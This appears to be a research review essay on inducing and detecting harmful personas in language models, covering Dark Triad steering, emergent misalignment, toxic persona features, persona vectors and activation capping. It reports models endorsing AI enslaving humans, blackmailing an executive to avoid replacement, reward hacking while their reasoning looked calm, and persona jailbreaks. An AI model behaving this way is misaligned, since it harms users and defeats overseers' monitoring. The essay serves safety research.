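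Perhaps these vectors mostly represent general distress. A distressed character might well answer that a smiling stranger "must have hidden motives", and might also admit to avoiding responsibility. Distress would be less likely to make a character boastful. Applying the paranoid vector to the dependent questions, and the dependent vector to the paranoid questions, would show whether each vector is specific to its disorder, but the published comparisons use only the matching questions.

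In four of the five sample questions, the disordered answer is the last option. If the whole test follows this pattern, a vector that merely made the model favour the last option would raise its score.

Combining steering with in-context examples, which are sample answers in the prompt that show the model how someone with the disorder would respond, often worked better than either method alone. Steering alone sometimes beat examples alone, notably in Llama 3.2 3B. Steering the earliest or last layers worked much less well and made Qwen produce garbled strings. Ravenda and colleagues did not try to find the best steering strength for each model, so their results probably understate what steering can do.

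The narcissistic persona was hard to elicit in the multiple-choice test but easy to recognise in conversation. A multiple-choice question requires the model to pick an openly unflattering option, whereas entitlement can affect everything a persona says. The conversational test was also lenient, since naming three of the ten disorders at random would include the right one 30% of the time. It had no unsteered conversations for comparison, so we don't know how often the expert would have found a disorder in the ordinary model.

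The main feature of schizoid personality disorder is detachment, and the expert often confused it with the schizotypal, paranoid and avoidant disorders. People with any of the four may avoid closeness, but for different reasons that 25 questions may not reveal. A monitor that reads conversations would probably also have trouble telling which of these disorders a detached persona resembles.

The experiment steers towards disorders, not traits. The HiTOP labels describe the users' posts but are not used to compute the vectors, so a borderline vector mixes negative affectivity, antagonism and disinhibition in unknown proportions. To compute a trait vector from the same data, a researcher could take the average activation for a user's posts labelled manipulative and subtract the average for that user's other posts. This would hold the writer and the diagnosis constant.

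### Sparse autoencoder features

A difference between averages gives one direction that may contain many things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to split activations into simpler parts. In the form that Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models*, build on, it first turns an activation h into a longer list z, then rebuilds the activation from z:

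z = ReLU(hW)

ĥ = zU

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and W and U are tables of adjustable weights. Training minimises a sum of two terms:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zⱼ‖uⱼ‖

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activation. The second penalises active entries in z, so only a few are above zero at a time. Each entry is called a feature. Its value zⱼ shows how active the feature is, and uⱼ, the matching row of U, is the direction it contributes to the activation. A researcher steers with a feature by adding a multiple of uⱼ to h.

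An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, so the researcher has to choose. One way is to search their labels. A language model usually writes these after looking at the texts that activate each feature, so a feature labelled "narcissistic" might respond to discussions of narcissists and have little to do with acting like one. The other way is by contrast. The researcher runs the model on texts with and without the trait and ranks the features by the difference in average activation:

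Δzⱼ = mean of zⱼ over D⁺ − mean of zⱼ over D⁻

*Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) selects features for Big Five traits in this way.

### Dark Triad features in Llama 3.3

In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Cameron Berg and Roshni Lulla (who also led the fine-tuning study of Dark Triad models) compared the two methods on Llama-3.3-70B. They had the model respond to 140 Dark Triad questionnaire statements in two or three sentences, once as a manipulator and once as a kind, ethical person. Bare statements of agreement or disagreement had produced no useful contrast. The three features that differed most between the two roles were labelled "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences". Searching the feature labels gave three entirely different features, for threats, narcissism and Machiavellian concepts.

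Berg and Lulla then gave the model the SD3, along with a set of moral dilemmas and their own questionnaire, the Behavioral Decision Task. The questionnaire describes 12 situations, such as selling a car with a hidden defect. The model rates its likely conduct in each from 1 to 5, with higher scores indicating darker conduct. They ran every test five times per condition.

| Condition | Decision task | SD3 | Harm endorsed, no greater good | Harm endorsed, greater good |
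|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.38 | 2.56 | 20% | 20% |
| Contrast features, strength 0.2 | 1.60 | 2.72 | 18% | 40% |
| Contrast features, strength 0.4 | 2.15 | 3.31 | 48% | 50% |
| Contrast features, strength −0.4 | 1.33 | 2.51 | 40% | 36% |
| Label features, strength 0.4 | 1.33 | 2.96 | 46% | 56% |
| Machiavellian prompt | 4.83 | 4.66 | 40% | 50% |

Both sets of features raised the SD3 score, but only the contrast features raised the decision score. Berg and Lulla conclude that features chosen by label may change what a model reports about itself without changing what it does. If so, suppressing a feature labelled "narcissistic" might make a model's questionnaire answers more modest but leave its conduct the same.

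The results on the moral dilemmas don't fit that conclusion, because the label features raised endorsement of harm about as much as the contrast features did. The comparison on the decision task was also uneven. Berg and Lulla tuned the number and strength of the features on that same task to work best for the contrast features, and did no such tuning for the label features. The decision task is also a kind of self-report, since the model is told it is taking a personality questionnaire and then rates what it would do.

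Negative steering, which was expected to make the model kinder, slightly lowered Machiavellianism and psychopathy but raised narcissism and roughly doubled the endorsement of harm. Because steering in either direction increased harm, some of the increase may come simply from disturbing the model. Steering with randomly chosen features would help separate this effect from that of a real dark trait.

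### How large is d = 10.62?

Berg and Lulla summarise the main effect on the decision task as d = 10.62. Cohen's d divides the difference between two averages by their pooled standard deviation. With the published standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.09, the calculation is approximately

d = (2.15 − 1.38) / √((0.05² + 0.09²) / 2) = 0.77 / 0.073 ≈ 10.6

In psychology, a d of 0.8 counts as large, but psychological studies usually divide the difference by the spread among people. Here, as in the prisoner's dilemma games, the divisor is only the variation between runs of one model, which is tiny. The high d therefore shows that the shift is repeatable, not that it is enormous. If the standard deviation were 0.6 points, roughly the spread among people on the SD3's narcissism scale, the same shift would give d ≈ 1.3.

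Steering raised the average score by 0.77 on a scale from 1 to 5, which still left it well below the midpoint. Four situations account for about three quarters of the total increase. The scores for reporting a colleague's error for personal advantage and for claiming credit for a team's work each rose from 2.0 to 4.0. The score for exploiting a misunderstanding rose by 1.6, and the score for retaliating for an insult rose by 1.4. Scores in some other situations hardly changed.

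A general habit of choosing higher numbers can't easily explain this. Four of the 12 items are reverse-scored, so the habit would have to raise every answer by about 2.3 points to lift the average score by 0.77.

Stronger steering, with five features instead of three, raised the decision score sharply to 4.00, but the model gave a usable answer to only three of the 12 items. Anyone who looked only at the average might have mistaken this collapse for a successful dark persona.

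### Do the features reinforce one another?

Berg and Lulla also steered each contrast feature separately. The "manipulation" feature raised the decision score by 0.19, "disregard for societal expectations" by 0.34 and "acting without consequences" by 0.32. These effects add up to 0.85, slightly more than the combined effect of 0.77, though the difference is small enough to be noise. Berg and Lulla nevertheless report synergy, by which they mean that the combined effect exceeded the sum.

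Particular items give better evidence of an interaction. For instance, exploiting a misunderstanding became likely only when all three features were active. Even this might not be real synergy, because the model has to answer with a whole number. Three effects that are each too weak to turn a 2 into a 3 may do so together, even if they simply add up inside the network.

The individual features affected different behaviours. The "manipulation" feature affected exploitation but not aggression or callousness, while "acting without consequences" affected both aggression and callousness. There were only a few items for each kind of behaviour, so these differences are suggestive at best.

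### Did steering leave deception untouched?

The paper's most surprising claim, which its title refers to, is that steering made the model exploitative without making it deceptive. Some of the evidence comes from a game in which the model sees the payoffs of two options and recommends one to a player who trusts it. The model made the same recommendations in every condition.

However, they were also identical under the Machiavellian prompt, which told the model to manipulate people for personal gain. When Berg and Lulla swapped the payoffs of the two options, the model still sent the same message. Its answers apparently did not depend on who would benefit, so the game was unlikely to detect an increase in lying.

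Two items in the decision task are more informative, one about concealing a car's defect from a buyer and the other about letting a colleague take the blame. Both stayed at 1.00 under steering, but the Machiavellian prompt must have raised them. Its average of 4.83 means a total of about 58 out of 60, and the other ten items can contribute at most 50, so these two must have totalled at least 8 out of 10. They can therefore detect a dishonest persona, and steering did not produce one on them.

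Two items are still very few, and some results that Berg and Lulla put in other categories also look like deception. The steered model became willing to let a false belief persist when it benefited, which they count as exploitation; to claim credit for other people's work, which they count as grandiosity; and to hide a sexually transmitted disease from a partner, which they count as endorsing harm. A clinician rating deceitfulness in the AMPD could reasonably include all three.

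Berg and Lulla suggest that safety training has protected honesty more strongly than other virtues. The fine-tuning study found more lying in its dark models, so any such protection is incomplete. A fair test would need a game in which the Machiavellian prompt reliably produces lies, so that a lack of lies under steering would be informative.

### Symptoms and emotions

Lee, Hwang and colleagues chose their features in a third way, by training a sparse autoencoder on sentences labelled with 12 symptoms of depression and mania, so that each symptom had its own feature from the start. The symptoms are not personality traits, but grandiosity, hostility, lack of remorse and risk-seeking closely resemble facets of antagonism and disinhibition. The researchers then used these features to steer Llama, Gemma and Qwen models.

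The steering changed decisions in simulated encounters. A model steered towards negativity, for example, chose aggressive, deceptive and avoidant actions more often and helpful ones less often. This is further evidence that steering can affect deception, although the model chose from a short list of actions that included deceiving the other player.

Some effects also lasted after the steering stopped. Over 50 rounds, the models answered 30 questions about the symptoms, each time seeing their previous answers to the other 29. The researchers steered the models only during the first 25 rounds, but many symptoms persisted to the end. The researchers interpret this as a network of symptoms that sustain one another, as some psychologists believe happens in human depression.

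A simpler explanation is that the model stayed consistent with the symptomatic answers already in the conversation. Lee, Hwang and colleagues reply that models showing several symptoms were more resistant to an instruction to answer normally than models showing one, even at similar levels of activation. But several related symptoms also describe a more complete character, which may be harder for a model to drop. Whatever the mechanism, a persona induced by steering can outlast the steering if its answers remain in the conversation.

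Most of this evidence comes from open models well behind the current frontier. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a frontier model at the time. They had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions and averaged the activations for each emotion. To isolate what was specific to an emotion, they subtracted the average across all the emotions and removed the main patterns found in emotionally neutral text.

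The Decoder reports that adding the "desperate" vector increased reward hacking and adding the "calm" vector reduced it. In a test where the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, an early version did so 22% of the time without steering, according to IT Brief. Adding the "desperate" vector raised that rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it.

Desperation is close to negative affectivity, but it is a passing state rather than a trait. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors track the emotion relevant to the current passage, and found no sign of a lasting mood. A model might therefore become desperate during one difficult task without having a generally anxious persona.

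In some runs, the steered model cheated without sounding desperate. Its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical, so a rater looking for anxious or unstable language in the transcript would have found none.

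## Is there one general harmful persona or several separate traits?

Most of the evidence fits a general harmful tendency with partly separable components. Training that makes a model worse in one respect usually makes it worse in several, though not always the same ones. But nearly all of it concerns antagonism and outright harm, and nobody appears to have tested whether the five AMPD domains vary separately in language models.

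A five-domain profile is only worth measuring if the domains vary separately. If personas were always as reckless, withdrawn and volatile as they were deceitful, one score would give the same information as the whole profile.

### How psychologists test this in people

Factor analysis looks for a few unobserved dimensions, called factors, that would explain why many scores correlate. One version, the bifactor model, splits a person's score x on a facet into three parts:

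x = λg + γs + ε

Here g is the person's level on a general factor that affects every facet, s is their level on a factor specific to one domain, and ε is everything else. The loadings λ and γ measure how strongly the facet depends on each factor. With standardised scores and independent factors, two facets from different domains correlate only through g. If both have a general loading of 0.7, their correlation is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If two facets from the same domain have those loadings but correlate at 0.65, the other 0.16 comes from the domain factor. The larger these domain contributions are, the more information a profile adds beyond a single overall score.

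In people, a general factor and more specific factors both seem to matter. Personality disorders overlap so much that a general factor of personality pathology appears in many datasets. Psychologists disagree about what it represents. It may be severity, which would make it close to Criterion A, the impaired functioning that correlates with all five domains in Thimm's pooled studies. Some of it may only reflect a habit of agreeing with unflattering statements, since so much of the data is self-report.

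The "dark core" is a narrower idea. In 2018 the psychologists Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler proposed that narcissism, psychopathy, sadism and similar traits share a selfish tendency, along with beliefs that justify it. This is the Dark Factor that Ferraz and colleagues used in their negotiation study. Critics say it is mostly antagonism under a new name. Even if the dark core is real, it would only make the facets within antagonism more redundant, and an antagonistic person could still be sociable or withdrawn, anxious or calm.

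### Emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence for a broad harmful persona in language models is emergent misalignment, first reported in February 2025. A later *Nature* paper, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke et al., 2026), describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks. The researchers then asked it eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Its answers included claims that AI should enslave humans, illegal advice and praise for Nazi ideology. GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated about 20% of the answers as misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

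Training on insecure code did not make the model broadly misaligned when the user in the examples had explicitly asked for such code, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's apparent intent matters. They also produced a similar misalignment by training on number sequences instead of code. A model had written these sequences under an instruction to be evil, and numbers such as 666 and 911 were common in them.

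Another of their controls is evidence against a single dimension from good to bad. They fine-tuned some models to comply with harmful requests, and those models did comply but did not show the same broad misalignment. The insecure-code models usually refused explicit harmful requests and gave malicious answers to innocent ones. Malice and willingness to help a malicious user are therefore at least partly separate.

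The misalignment was also stronger when a question resembled the training data, for example when the model had to answer inside a Python template. Some models misbehaved only when a trigger word was present. The persona affects answers on many subjects but can appear in only a narrow range of situations, so a clinician would hesitate to call it a trait.

### The toxic persona feature

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked inside the network for the cause of emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Training on wrong answers in any of these fields produced broad misalignment, and more of it than training on insecure code did. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting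 a Ponzi scheme.

Wang and colleagues then compared the models before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They picked 1,000 features whose activation had risen, steered GPT-4o with each one, and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, activates on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that tell a model to adopt a lawless persona. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The change in its activation separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Its activation rose even when only 5% of the training data was bad, a level at which answers to the test questions did not yet show any misalignment.

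Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters, including villains, from its original training text. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to give bad advice, so training on bad advice makes the model act more like a villain in other ways too. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated its misalignment, and this improvement was also general. On a wider test, all the harmful behaviours declined, although some did not return fully to normal.

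This looks much like a general factor, but the selection method made that result more likely. Wang and colleagues ranked features by their average rise across nine misaligned models, then selected those with the largest effect on one overall misalignment score. A feature that affected only deceit, or only one of the models, would probably not have been among the final ten.

### A general factor across 24 models

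Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, found a general factor in models as their developers released them. They tested 24 models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.2, on 904 scenarios, many of which had users apply pressure over several turns. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the results from 1 (worst conduct) to 5 (best), and the researchers grouped these scores into 37 behaviours, such as sycophancy and strategic deception. Models that did well on one behaviour usually did well on others. The average correlation was 0.54, and the first principal component (the weighted sum that captures the most variation) accounted for 60.2% of the variance, compared with 7.8% for the second.

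The 60.2% is mostly another way of stating the average correlation. When k scores all correlate at r, the first component's share is

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

which gives 55% for 37 scores correlating at 0.54.

Petrova and Burden kept only the first component because it alone explained more variance than random data would produce. But with only 24 models, a component had to explain about 14% of the variance to pass this test. A real second factor that explained 10% would have failed, so the result does not rule out separate domains. They acknowledge that their sample is too small for the usual checks.

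The factor may also reflect differences between developers more than differences between personas. A developer that trains hard against deception probably trains hard against manipulation too, and more capable models scored better overall (r = 0.72). Using a single judge could have strengthened the factor, because a good general impression of a model can raise all its scores. In a validation study, the judge's scores agreed well with people's (r = 0.84), but the judge and the people rarely identified the same specific failures.

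One behaviour, self-preservation, had a slightly negative loading of −0.11. Petrova and Burden interpret this as tension between self-preservation and alignment. But if they scored it like the other behaviours, a negative loading would mean the better models handled these scenarios slightly worse. With 24 models, −0.11 is also hard to distinguish from zero.

### Misaligned in different ways

Wang and colleagues also found differences when they measured several harmful behaviours separately instead of using a single score. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention wanting control or to violate privacy, and those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. The ten features' directions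 were more alike than random directions but not identical, as one would expect if the features combined a shared tendency with specific ones.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* that harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for deception, manipulation, sarcasm and jailbreak personas in four open-weight models. Steering aligned models with individual features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. The toxic persona is therefore probably not the only feature that can cause misalignment.

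The largest comparison is by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets, giving 104 combinations, and measured eight behaviours:

- abusive content
- anti-human sentiment
- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- other dangerous content
- deception
- discrimination
- hallucination
- sycophancy

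They left out questions on the subject of the training data, so that a model trained on bad medical advice would not count as broadly misaligned for giving more of it. For each behaviour they calculated

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the rate before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards. A rise from 60% to 80% gives 0.5, because it uses up half of the remaining room.

Domingues and colleagues also gave each fine-tuned model Betley's eight questions and combined the answers into a single score. The score tracked the average change across the eight behaviours well (ρ = 0.84), but it left 40.5% of the variation in the profiles unexplained. Two fine-tuned models with the same score typically differed by 0.28 on whichever behaviour separated them most, while measuring the same model again on different questions typically gave a difference of 0.07. The score predicted anti-human sentiment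 well (R² = 0.79) and deception poorly (R² = 0.28).

The 40.5% may overstate the share of harmful behaviour that is independent of a general factor, because a better general measure might explain more of the profile. Of the 5,356 possible pairs of models, 1,317 had identical scores, which suggests that many models shared one score, most likely zero. The eight questions may have missed the change in those models. One dataset of wrong mathematics answers, for instance, averaged zero on the questions but raised deception by 0.31.

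The formula also gives extra weight to deception, because the original models already gave deceptive answers to 46% to 70% of the deception items. A ten-point rise from 60% counts as 0.25, compared with 0.11 for the same rise from 10%. This may partly explain why deception caused so many of the largest differences.

The profiles became more alike at high levels of misalignment, and those of the five fine-tuned models with the highest scores overlapped substantially. Domingues and colleagues note that this may be a ceiling effect, since profiles have less room to differ near the top of the scale. The overlap would also fit a pattern in which misalignment takes several forms when mild but looks much the same across models when severe.

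Models can appear to have different harmful traits when they have the same trait to different degrees. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models misaligned by trivia data scored 0.92 for choosing harmful intentions, while models misaligned by code scored 0.19. But across 15 models, the ranking by harmful intentions closely matched the ranking by actual harmfulness (ρ = 0.90), so the trivia models may just have had more of the same trait.

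### Nineteen traits in pairs

In their July 2026 audit, Zeng and colleagues found that steering towards two traits at once sometimes weakened both. They tried every pair of 19 general traits, including evil, angry, apathetic, sycophantic and the Big Five, and compared each trait's score in the pair with its score when steered alone.

| Outcome | Definition | Pairs | Average similarity of the two vectors (cosine) |
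|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive | Both traits score at least 50 and neither loses more than 20 points | 64 | 0.13 |
| Dominant | One trait scores at least 50 while the other loses more than 20 points | 67 | −0.02 |
| Destructive | Both traits lose more than 20 points | 40 | 0.24 |

Steering the model towards evil and anger together weakened both traits. The same happened with evil and sarcasm, and with evil and sycophancy. If these traits were expressions of one persona, steering towards two of them should have strengthened both. Both traits weakened in 40 pairs, none of which included a trait the model strongly showed by default, such as conscientiousness.

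The vectors also point in different directions. Two vectors have a cosine of 1 if they point the same way and 0 if their directions are unrelated, so even the destructive pairs overlapped only modestly on average. Excessive steering may explain some of the collapses, but it probably doesn't explain why only certain pairs collapsed, because the combined vectors should be similar in length. Two vectors of equal length with cosine c have a sum √(2 + 2c) times as long as either one, which is 1.57 at the destructive pairs' average cosine and 1.50 at the constructive pairs' average. Real vectors vary in length, so the actual difference may not be this small.

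These results are weaker evidence for separate traits than they seem, because they show whether two interventions work together, not whether traits rise and fall together. Steering towards anger alone and scoring the other 18 traits would test that more directly. The pairwise test also used only one model, one layer and the maximum strength for every vector. Only a few of the 19 traits, such as neuroticism and perhaps apathy, resemble clinical traits (negative affectivity and detachment, respectively).

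### Persona-model collapse

Every explanation so far has assumed that a misaligned model has a fairly stable character. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026, presented at ICML), Costa and Vicente argue that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to represent characters and keep them distinct, and that the default persona may become darker as well.

One study compared GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large Qwen models in their original form, after training on insecure code, and after training on secure code. Each version played 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. As each character, it answered 30 questions about moral values ten times each, on a scale from 0 to 5.

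The two measures come from *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025). Susceptibility is the standard deviation of the characters' average answers to a question, averaged over the questions, so it is high when the characters differ a lot. Robustness is 1 divided by the typical standard deviation of one character's repeated answers, so it is high when each character is consistent.

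Insecure-code training raised susceptibility by 70% on average and lowered robustness by 75%. Secure-code training lowered robustness by 60%, so fine-tuning itself caused much of the inconsistency. These falls mean that repeated answers varied about four times as much after insecure-code training and two and a half times as much after secure-code training. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after secure-code training and 73% after insecure-code training. The earlier ICML abstract by Costa and Vicente reported average changes of 55% in susceptibility and 65% in robustness for a slightly different set of models.

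The rise in susceptibility doesn't fit the theory well, because the characters' answers moved further apart. Costa and Vicente interpret this as a loss of nuance, with every character becoming all-or-nothing. A habit of choosing extreme numbers could also spread the answers out while keeping the characters distinct. If three characters who averaged 2, 3 and 4 now average 0, 3 and 5, they are still in the same order. Checking whether the order is the same after fine-tuning would help distinguish collapse from a new answering habit. The insecure GPT-4o gave the correct number every time when it only had to look one up in a table, so a general inability to follow instructions doesn't explain the change.

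The internal evidence is modest. Costa and Vicente recorded the activations of one Qwen model under 1,000 persona prompts and calculated the participation ratio:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is the variance along one independent direction. The ratio would be 10 if the personas varied equally along ten directions and 1 if they varied along only one. At the last layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower in the insecure version than in the original, a drop about seven percentage points larger than in the secure version. Averaged over all 94 layers, this difference between the two versions was only half a percentage point.

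Their strongest argument against the idea that the models simply switch to a villain persona comes from answers given without any role-play. Most of the insecure models rated nearly all the moral values highly, including care and fairness, whereas the original models rated care and fairness low when told to play toxic characters. But a response bias would also produce high ratings for everything, so this result may reflect the questionnaire more than the persona.

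### A network of symptoms

In network theory, which the psychologist Denny Borsboom developed for human mental disorders, symptoms occur together because they cause one another, so the theory doesn't require an underlying trait. For example, guilt may lower a person's mood, low mood may lead to hopelessness, and hopelessness may deepen the guilt. This loop can continue after the original trigger has gone.

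Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested this account in 12 models. When they steered one symptom of depression upward, other symptoms of depression rose in later rounds, and the same happened with symptoms of mania. Links between depressive and manic symptoms were weaker and often negative. The links within each group became denser in larger models. The steered symptoms often persisted after the steering stopped.

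The manic cluster combined symptoms that resemble antagonism with one that resembles disinhibition, so it spans two AMPD domains, much as HiTOP's broader externalizing factor does. But the researchers had chosen the symptoms as six pairs of opposites, each with one depressive and one manic symptom, which made two opposing clusters likely. They also did not test personality pathology.

Correlations alone cannot distinguish a network from a shared cause, because both can produce the same pattern. Interventions can. If a shared cause produces all the symptoms, raising one of them should leave the others unchanged, just as warming a thermometer doesn't give the patient a fever. In a network, the others should follow. Steering is a less clean intervention than it sounds, however, because a vector for hostility may also contain a general villain direction that raises everything at once. A researcher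 could remove that shared part, u, before steering:

v′ = v − (v · u)u

Here u has length 1. If v′ still raised the other symptoms over several rounds, the network account would gain much stronger support.

The four accounts make different predictions:

| Account | Raising one harmful trait | Repeating the test | Factor analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One broad persona | Raises most harmful traits | Gives a similar profile | One large factor |
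| Separate traits | Raises only closely related traits | Gives a similar profile | Several factors, perhaps the five domains |
| Persona-model collapse | Makes many characters extreme and inconsistent | Gives a different profile | Weak or unstable factors |
| Symptom network | Raises linked symptoms one after another | Depends on how far the symptoms have spread | Clusters that can look like factors |

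Several of these accounts could be true of the same model. Lulla and colleagues found that fine-tuning on one Dark Triad trait raised the others, which fits the first account but doesn't rule out the fourth.

### The missing experiment

No study from 2026 appears to have tested the five-domain structure directly. Petrova and Burden come closest, but they used no clinical items and induced no personas. A proper test could induce each of the 25 AMPD facets in each of ten base models from different developers, once by prompting and once by fine-tuning. With the unmodified models, that would give 510 profiles.

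Researchers should induce one facet at a time. If a prompt for antagonism listed manipulativeness, deceitfulness and grandiosity together, the prompt itwould itself create the correlation they expect to find. They should also include models fine-tuned on insecure code or bad advice, because personas that arise by accident may have a different structure from deliberately induced ones.

Observers would rate each model's behavior in several situations for each facet, across all five domains. The pathological choice would be to act or agree in half of the situations and to refrain or refuse in the other half, so that a general tendency to agree could not be mistaken for a trait. Different raters should score different facets, because otherwise one rater's bad impression of a persona could by itself create a general factor.

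Before the factor analysis, the researchers should subtract each base model's average scores from those of its personas. This would stop differences between companies from appearing as a trait. They could then compare one factor, five correlated factors and a bifactor model, and check which best predicts the correlations in base models left out of the analysis. To compare a factor with its human counterpart, they could use Tucker's congruence coefficient:

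φ = Σab / √(Σa² × Σb²)

Here a and b are a facet's loadings in people and in models, respectively. Psychologists usually treat two factors as the same if the coefficient is 0.95 or higher, and as fairly similar if it is 0.85 to 0.94. The human loadings should come from ratings by other people, because self-reports may have a different structure.

Repeating the tests in new conversations would show whether the personas are stable enough to have a structure at all. For some personas, removing the induced trait halfway through a long conversation would show whether the other traits fade with it or sustain one another. A close match to the human factors might arise simply because models learn from human writing which traits go together. Such a match would still justify using a five-domain profile to describe personas, but it would not show that the traits arise in models as they do in people.

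## Could clinical traits help detect persona drift?

Several detectors can show that a model has moved away from its default persona, but most give little information about the new one. Clinical traits could describe it. However, no published monitor appears to use the AMPD's traits. A profile of many traits would also raise more false alarms than one overall score unless its designers set the thresholds carefully.

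### Persona vectors

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which measure a trait from the network's activations as the model answers. A language model takes a written description of the trait, such as sycophancy, and writes instructions to show it, instructions to avoid it, and questions that could elicit it. The target model answers the questions under both sets of instructions, and the direction *v* is the difference between its average activations under the two sets, as in steering.

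Monitoring leaves the activations alone and measures how far they already point along *v*:

p = (h · v) / ‖v‖

The callousness direction in the earlier steering example, (1.2, 0, −0.4), has a length of about 1.26. An activation of (1.0, 3.0, 2.0) gives p = (1.2 − 0.8) / 1.26 = 0.32, and the steered activation of (1.6, 3.0, 1.8) gives 0.95. Neither value is very informative on its own, so a developer would compare the average over a reply with the model's usual value.

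The readings seem to reflect how strong a trait is, as well as whether it is present. *Neural Transparency* (2025) had a model write system prompts expressing a trait at five levels, and the persona scores rose roughly in line with the level. But those prompts described the trait openly, and a drifting model has no such description in its context.

Persona vectors can also flag training data before anyone trains on it, as Wang notes in *Nautilus Compass* (2026). The method compares each answer in the training data with the answer the model would have given to the same question:

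Δp = p(training answer) − p(model's own answer)

The subtraction is needed because some questions raise the reading regardless of the answer. If the average Δp for callousness is well above zero, training on the data will probably make the model more callous. This check might flag data like the cynical questionnaire answers in the Dark Triad fine-tuning study.

Researchers would still have to build vectors for the clinical facets. The closest existing vectors are among those that Zeng and colleagues tested for 53 traits, 17 of which describe how a therapist behaves. A psychologist who had not seen the results marked ten of the 17 as undesirable, including premature reassurance, excessive validation and over-intimacy. Neither of the two models tested showed any of the ten strongly by default, but steering brought out most of them. Vectors can therefore work for quite specific failings in dealing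 with people, which is encouraging for facets such as manipulativeness.

Testing a trait at every layer and strength takes around 10 GPU-hours, so testing all 25 facets would take about 250 for each model. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) cautions that a persona vector is a useful summary but not a complete account of the mechanism. A low reading for deceitfulness doesn't prove the model is honest, because the model may be deceitful in a way the vector misses.

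### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a model is from its default persona, regardless of which persona it is moving towards. The researchers had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 characters, including consultants, jesters and ghosts. Each character answered 240 questions under five versions of its instructions. The researchers used a judge model to discard answers that didn't take on the role, then averaged the activations for the rest.

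They then looked for the direction along which the characters differed most. This direction was similar in all three models, with evaluators and consultants at one end and bards and ghosts at the other. The default persona was almost at the consultants' end. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation for the default persona minus the average for all the characters.

A parallel analysis of 240 traits put "conscientious", "methodical" and "calm" near the default persona and "flippant", "mercurial" and "bitter" far from it. This ordering looks a little like a scale of disinhibition and negative affectivity. But the roles least like Gemma's default persona included the narcissist and the poet, so a monitor that used only this axis would flag a lot of harmless eccentricity.

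To study drift, Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to their default persona when helping with code or writing, but drifted in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. They drifted most when the simulated user asked them to reflect on their own workings, demanded descriptions of inner experience, asked for a particular authorial voice or disclosed emotional distress.

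The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous reply. The position therefore seems to reflect the last message more than a lasting change of character. A monitor should track it over many turns before anyone calls it a trait.

Position on the axis also predicted harm to some extent. The researchers gave Qwen 3 32B and the other models a role and an unrelated question, followed by one of 440 harmful requests. The further a model's first answer was from the default persona, the more often its next answer was harmful (r = 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation). The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the default, but the demon roles produced more harmful answers.

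That correlation was found in models that had been told to play the personas, so it may not hold for drift that no one requested. It also concerns compliance with harmful requests, which was partly separate from malice in the emergent misalignment experiments.

The researchers reduced harm by limiting how far the activations could move, a method they call activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

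Here *v* is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest value allowed. If τ is 5 and an activation has a value of 2 along the axis, the formula adds 3*v* to raise it to 5. An activation at 7 stays the same. Capping activations in several layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four capability benchmarks.

The 60% reduction may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose the best layers and limits using the same kinds of test that produced it. The jailbreaks originally worked 65% to 89% of the time, so roughly a quarter to a third would still succeed. None of the three models was at the frontier. Because the users were simulated, the study can't show how often real conversations drift.

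### Detectors that read only the text

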